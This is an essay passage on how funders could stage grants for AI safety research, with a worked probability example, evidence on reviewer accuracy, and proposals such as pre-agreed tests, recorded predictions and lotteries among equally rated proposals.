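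Staged funding gives many groups a little money, then much more to those that do well. Lewars recommends a chain of funders because a $100,000 first grant and a $100 million expansion need different speeds, checks and risk tolerance. The post *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes starting with large grants and growing to $1 billion if the results remain good and returns haven't diminished.

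Staged funding helps most when a problem is too expensive for small groups. Suppose twenty groups each have an idea with a 5% chance of working at full scale, and the funder can afford to expand four. If it picks four at random, the chance that at least one works is 19%. If its reviewers could always recognise the ideas that work, the chance would be 64%. The actual chance lies between these figures, depending on how accurate the reviewers are.

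Past studies give mixed evidence on that accuracy. In Fortin and Currie's data, track records predicted later output better than the council's decisions to increase grants did. Early citations are a risky guide because disruptive papers tend to gain recognition late. A one-year first grant also lacks the long horizon and tolerance of failure that HHMI offered.

Current examples don't test the reviewers much. Resolution will receive $52 million of its $160 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing. These conditions depend on whether it can use the money, not whether its research works. LawZero was among the first 60 Alignment Project grantees and received the C$300 million from Canada and Germany within about a year, too soon for the governments to have relied much on results from the earlier grant.

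A better condition would be a test that the group and the funder agree on in advance, such as whether a method still works on a model that the group hasn't seen. A clear negative result should count as success, because other groups can learn from it what to avoid. The funder should record its reviewers' predictions before each decision and later compare them with what happened.

The funder also needs to follow the groups it rejects. If it tracks only the winners, it can't tell whether they did well because reviewers chose wisely or because they received more money. A simple solution is to hold a lottery among proposals that reviewers rate equally, like the four in the National Academies' example. The funder could assign some winners to work within a large laboratory and others to work independently with the same budget and access to models. This would probably take several rounds, since breakthroughs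 are rare and a dozen projects might produce none. In the meantime, the funder could compare more frequent outcomes, such as how many results other groups reproduce and how often a project changes direction after a surprise.
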